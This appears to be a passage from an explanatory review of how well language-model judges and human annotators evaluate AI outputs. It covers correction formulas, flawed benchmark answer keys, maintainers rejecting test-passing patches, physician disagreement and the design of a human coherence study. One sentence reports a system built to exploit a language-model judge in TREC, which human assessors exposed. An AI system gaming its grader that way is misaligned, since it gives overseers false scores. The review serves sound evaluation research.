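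In experiments on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, yes-or-no verdicts gave a gain of less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the gain slightly. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but this doesn't affect the proof.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. For instance, an agent may struggle to repair a database, while a judge can check the repair against a reference solution. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain is a factor of four. Lee and colleagues also found that the benefit of using a judge depends on the task. None of their seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, made the Rogan–Gladen correction more precise than human labels alone on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving one chatbot. The cheaper GPT-4.1 mini did so on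 AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

### A gate that reports no defects

The ordering agent's release gate failed none of the 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. When the formula is used to estimate a defect rate, sensitivity is the share of defective conversations that the gate fails, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it passes. Because the gate failed no conversations, the observed defect rate is zero and the numerator is specificity minus 1, which is zero or negative. The corrected defect rate is therefore zero or an impossible negative number, regardless of how many defects people found.

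Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing can't put any limit on the true defect rate. This is right for their gate, which didn't use the quality scores and so had zero sensitivity to these defects. With perfect specificity, the correction formula then becomes 0/0. But the conclusion is too strong as a general rule. If a judge reliably flagged 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would suggest that at most about 15% were defective.

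Prediction-powered inference still works in this case, but the gate doesn't improve the estimate. Every gate score is zero, so the estimate equals the average of the human labels.

When a gate flags only a few conversations, the corrected defect rate depends heavily on the gate's error rates. Zhang and colleagues calculated the true rate behind a reported defect rate of 10%, assuming a sensitivity between 0.18 and 0.22. If specificity were between 0.95 and 1, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. If specificity were 0.90, false alarms could account for every flag, and the corrected rate would be zero. Zhang and colleagues present the range only as an illustration, because nobody had measured the specificity and the sensitivity came from counting recurring problems instead of conversations.

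### What no correction can repair

Both methods estimate the score that the human annotators would have given to all the outputs. If the annotators measure the wrong thing, the corrected score will too. In Rodrigues's study, people following the first judge's instructions would also have counted a planner's report of a teammate's error as a contradiction, so correcting the judge with their labels would have left most of the apparent effect of broadcasting in place. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as correct, and Arawjo leaves the choice of what to measure to other work.

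Mistaken labels cause a similar problem. When a judge correctly fails an output but the annotator misses the defect, the correction treats the verdict as a false rejection and raises the system's score. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and annotators accept every correct output and a fifth of the wrong ones. Their pass rate is 76%, so the correction would move a perfect judge's score from 70% to 76%. An estimate from 500 such labels alone would have a 95% interval of about 72% to 80%, which excludes the true value.

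## What human evaluation of meaning adds, and its own errors

Human labels can be worth collecting even when some are wrong, if people notice things that a judge and its rubric miss. The most direct evidence comes from studies in which people rechecked work that an automatic grader had already marked. In several of these studies the grader was a set of tests or fixed rules, so people may have added more than they would to the grading of a good model judge.

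### Deciding what counts as correct

A judge compares an output with the standard it receives, and that standard may be wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty and graduate researchers review benchmark questions in their own subfields. On four benchmarks, these physicists examined the 250 questions on which the automatic grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. They assigned each question to one cause:

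| Benchmark | Flawed question or answer key | Grader rejected a right answer | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model had made a real mistake on only 12 of the 250. PHYBench's rule-based grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, although it equals the answer key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Model judges are better at recognising such equivalences, and the HLE-Physics judge wrongly rejected only four answers. A better judge wouldn't have helped with the other 86 questions, because the question or its reference answer was defective. In another benchmark, CritPt, one question required an energy but didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

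After the physicists removed the flawed questions from HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Much of that rise comes from the method, because they looked for flaws only in questions the model had failed. Removing 86 questions on which the model scored zero would raise 47.3% to about 82% by arithmetic alone. The physicists also would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong key. The CMT-Benchmark result is more convincing because they reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same model judge before and after.

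Software benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that required an exact warning message, although the task description never mentioned a warning. The project's developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the agent couldn't see. OpenAI hired professional developers to screen the benchmark for problems like this, but Ansari and colleagues note that later audits found more defects in software benchmarks.

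### Failures that nobody had listed

To study what tests leave out, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to merge.

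Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, and three had formatting problems. In one, the reviewers found the main function missing or wrong even though every test passed. They estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average and at least 15 minutes each.

Four patches are a small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, who decide what to merge. A model judge with a criterion for documentation might also have caught several of these problems, but someone has to know that a project cares about documentation before writing that criterion. Similarly, human reviewers of the ordering agent found 15 recurring problems that its rubric didn't cover, and its developers could then propose criteria for them.

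Reading failures closely can also show what kind of mistake a model makes. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still mostly failed after the repairs. On one, it correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether the model made an error like this or didn't know the physics.

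### Whether a result serves its purpose

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by older agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

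METR used that 68% as a baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests wouldn't be merged, and the agents' average score was 24 percentage points lower than their average test score. Some rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the bug, while others worked but didn't meet the project's code standards.

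The adjustment is rough. With 47 patches, the baseline's 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so an adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars omit this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch and that every rejection of a merged patch is noise, although a project's standards may have changed since the merge. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so current agents may do much better.

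Both METR studies compare human evaluation with tests, not with model judges. They show that tests miss much of what maintainers care about, but they don't measure how much of it a model judge would miss.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected work tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled deliverables from a model and a professional. They often considered structure, style and relevance as well as accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions fully.

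OpenAI, which built the benchmark, also trained a model to make these comparisons. Each grader's verdict is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is one minus the difference between two verdicts. The automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. If wins and losses were equally common, random verdicts would agree about 50% of the time, and the grader's improvement over chance would be about three quarters of the experts'. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

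### A check from outside the models

The GPT-5-based GDPval grader agreed less with the experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Detecting this required the experts' verdicts. Similarly, human assessors in the TREC search evaluation exposed a system built to exploit the language model judge.

People have biases too, but they are less likely to share a particular model's misconceptions. That advantage shrinks if they use a model while grading or writing the answer key. In a physics benchmark discussed below, some experts used AI tools to help with their own solutions. A study that relies on human labels as an independent check should therefore report whether annotators used such tools.

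### Where a judge matches typical annotators

RuVerBench shows how much work careful human labeling takes. Peng and colleagues tested several teams of annotators on a pilot set, hired the most accurate ones and trained them further. The hired annotators and the internal group agreed on 90.4% of the 2,458 items (Cohen's kappa 0.808), which left about 236 disagreements to settle. The work took about 500 person-hours, or roughly six minutes per label.

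Even so, the best model judge slightly outscored the average of the two groups on research reports and came within about a point of it on coding. On criteria this specific, a developer who asks a busy colleague to label outputs without a pilot or training may well get worse labels than from the best model judges.

In other settings, automated graders have agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people independently graded a shuffled packet of answers. On the random part of the sample, they agreed with each other on 89 of 96 clear comparisons, and the grades they settled on matched the automated grader's on 92 of 99. The human grades still changed individual results, restoring two positive cases and removing three.

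*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on HealthBench about as often as physicians agreed with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found a small gap when it checked its own graders against physicians' labels for 52 of the English cases. On the objective criteria in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts agreed with one another almost perfectly, so most of its grader's disagreements with them were probably the grader's mistakes.

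| Material | People with one another | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Objective criteria, *MKA* | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Random sample, *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | 92.7% | 92.9% |
| Work deliverables, Patwardhan and colleagues | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| English health cases, *JHealthBench-L* (balanced F1) | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |

Where people often disagree, matching the rate at which they agree with each other is a low standard for a model judge. The average of several people's scores is usually a better standard than one person's score. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, graders disagreed substantially about individual statements, but the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.718 with the graders' average across 59 statements.

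### Why experts disagree

HealthBench has enough labels to examine disagreement in detail. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they said "met" 77% of the time, two random graders with the same habit would disagree on about 35%. Using the paper's figure of 0.22 for disagreement between pairs of physicians, kappa is only about

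$$1 - \frac{0.22}{2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23} = 0.38$$

Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts (81.8%) was specific to the case or came from inconsistency within one person's grading. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% and differences between individual physicians explained 2.4%, so strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

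When the user's question left out relevant information or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a 20% disagreement rate to 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. More context should therefore help, but most of the disagreement would remain, because missing or ambiguous context explained only about 3% of the variation.

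People disagree most on borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier work in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall but 48% on borderline abnormal cells. A study that includes only obvious successes and failures will make both people and model judges look more reliable than they are.

### When the experts are wrong

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, or write one into the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics problems, each of which would typically take a leading specialist up to a day. The problems ask for numerical answers to avoid using a model judge, which could introduce its own errors.

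GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems. The researchers consulted the experts who had written those problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Against the corrected solutions, Astra's answers to all the affected problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A judge given the original solutions as references would have marked those correct answers wrong, and checking its verdicts against the experts' answer key would not have revealed the mistakes.

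The errors were found because the answers were numbers that someone could recalculate. An error in a reviewer's opinion of a design document is much harder to find. Disagreement with the model also prompted the recheck, so a mistake shared by Astra and an expert could have gone unnoticed.

Fluent or polished text may mislead people as well as models. The lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to prefer longer documents, and surface features partly predicted the human votes in MT-Bench. Such features sometimes reflect real quality, as formatting does in a slide deck, but good formatting is no evidence that the figures on the slides are right.

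Long records are difficult to grade carefully. The coding trajectories in RuVerBench average 49,400 tokens, or perhaps 37,000 words, which would take about two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers will usually search or skim instead. Dietz notes in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that even highly trained experts get tired, grade inconsistently and miss details. None of the studies above measured how quickly these problems appear when people grade agent trajectories.

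Expert evaluation also takes a lot of time. A GDPval comparison took over an hour on average, and the benchmark used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. If experts do each comparison separately, evaluating one model takes about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

### A human study of coherence

Khan plans a 100-item human check of S-Bus's coherence results, and the evidence on human error suggests how to design it.

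The raters should understand the material. For the Django tasks, they should be developers who know Django, PostgreSQL and SQLite and had no part in building S-Bus. Two of them would rate every item independently, and a third would settle disagreements. Each item would contain the task and all four final documents, because raters without this context are more likely to disagree. The organisers would shuffle the items and remove the judge's verdict, the agents' names and any sign of whether conflict control was on.

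"Is this coherent?" is too vague to ask raters. They could instead decide whether the documents contain two statements that can't both be true or can't both be followed, and quote the two passages if so. Repeated work needs a separate question, so that raters don't count it as a contradiction. Raters would answer "contradiction", "no contradiction" or "unclear". If they choose "unclear", they would state whether information is missing or both readings are reasonable.

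The third person would see the quoted passages and the raters' reasons, but not the raters' names or the judge's verdict. The original ratings must stay on record, because agreement calculated after discussion is a poor measure of how reliable the raters were. The results should also include the "unclear" items, which can make up much of the sample, as they did in Khan's check of document use.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) is a good example of how to compare a judge with human graders. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics graded 159 items, three drawn at random from each of 53 conditions, without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. Each physician was then scored against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. This gave a range of human scores to compare with the judge's.

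The study's rule for accepting the judge is weaker. The judge could pass if the 95% confidence interval for its score included the physicians' average. A smaller sample widens the interval, so the judge would be more likely to pass on less evidence. A better rule would set a minimum score in advance and require the whole interval to lie above it.

### Planted contradictions

S-Bus's judge called all 600 sets of documents coherent when each agent had its own document. If that is nearly right, a random sample of 100 of those sets would contain almost no contradictions and reveal little about the judge's recall. The study could therefore add 50 sets with a planted contradiction and 50 with a harmless rewording. The contradictions should include easy ones, such as two different percentages in one document, and harder ones, such as a PostgreSQL script alongside a description that specifies SQLite.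 Where possible, the organisers should run the code to confirm that it fails.

The planted items test the raters too. If people find only 40 of the 50 contradictions, their verdict of "no contradiction" on S-Bus's real documents may also be wrong. Spreading the planted items across each session would show whether raters miss more as they get tired. At 15 minutes per item, two raters would need about 100 hours in total for all 200 items, so the sessions should be short.

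### What 100 items can show

Suppose the judge and the settled human labels agree on 90 of the 100 unaltered items. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 90 out of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. The table gives intervals for this and other possible results:

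| Result | What it estimates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge matches people on 90 of 100 items | Agreement | 83% to 94% |
| Judge finds 9 of 10 natural contradictions | Recall | 60% to 98% |
| Judge finds 45 of 50 planted contradictions | Recall on planted cases | 79% to 96% |
| People find no contradictions in 100 items | Share with a contradiction that people can find | 0% to 4% |

If 90 of the 100 items are coherent, a judge that always answers "coherent" would reach 90% agreement. That is enough to reject the hypothesis that the judge is no better than a coin toss, even though it detects no contradictions. The 50 planted contradictions rule out such a judge, because it would miss all of them. If the study requires the whole interval for recall to lie above 75%, the judge has to find at least 44 of the 50. That result would apply only to contradictions like the planted ones, which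 may be easier or harder to detect than those that agents produce.

A sample of 100 is too small to show whether conflict control has a modest effect. If 90% of documents are coherent with it and 80% without it, a study needs about 200 sets in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These calculations assume that the sets are independent, so the organisers should take only one set from each run and spread the sample over many tasks.

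*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, lists details that would also help readers of this study, including the number of graders, their qualifications, how the organisers recruited and trained them, and how much they agreed. For an automated grader, the list also covers whether anyone checked its grades against people's and what they found.

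### Dividing the work

The cheapest arrangement is for a language model judge to grade everything and a person to review its verdicts. Dietz argues that this leads to rubber-stamping, because people who see the judge's verdict before forming their own opinion tend to accept it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes the same problem developing in loops where people correct a judge.

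A high approval rate for automated grades doesn't mean that experts would have given the same grades. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts first scored answers to business cases with their own rubrics, then reviewed the automated grades. They found 96% of those grades acceptable or mainly acceptable, but their own scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the automated ones. That was close to the agreement among the experts, so they may have regarded a wide range of scores as reasonable.

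People can instead label outputs without seeing the judge's verdict. This keeps their labels independent, which is necessary both for validating a judge and for correcting its scores. It is also the most tiring option, especially if people have to give a long output a single overall score, so it is better for people to label a sample and have the judge grade the rest.

Dietz proposes that people decide which information matters and the model looks for it. In the prototype, an expert reads anonymised answers about the avocado industry, highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico and writes a short note on it. A model rewrites the note as a question that it can check in every answer, and the expert marks the point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The tool then shows which passages match, so the expert can reword a question that is too broad or too narrow.

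This division seems sensible, because experts don't have to repeat the same check hundreds of times and every criterion can be traced to a person. But Dietz doesn't report an experiment comparing it with the alternatives. There is also a risk, as with any checklist, that the judge will miss problems nobody has noticed before. Criteria from other people can help fill these gaps, and *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* looks for complementary roles for criteria written by experts, ordinary users and models.

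Another common arrangement is for the judge to decide the clear cases and send doubtful ones to people. This works only if the judge's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs have a defect and the judge sorts them as follows:

| Judge's decision | Outputs | With a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Confident pass | 850 | 40 |
| Unsure, sent to a person | 100 | 30 |
| Confident fail | 50 | 30 |

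If people read only the 100 doubtful outputs, they will miss the 40 defects that the judge confidently passed. Reading another 100 outputs chosen at random from the confident passes would turn up about five of those defects on average, with a 99% chance of finding at least one. The other defects would remain, but the developer would learn that about one confident pass in twenty is defective and could see what kind of defect the judge is missing.
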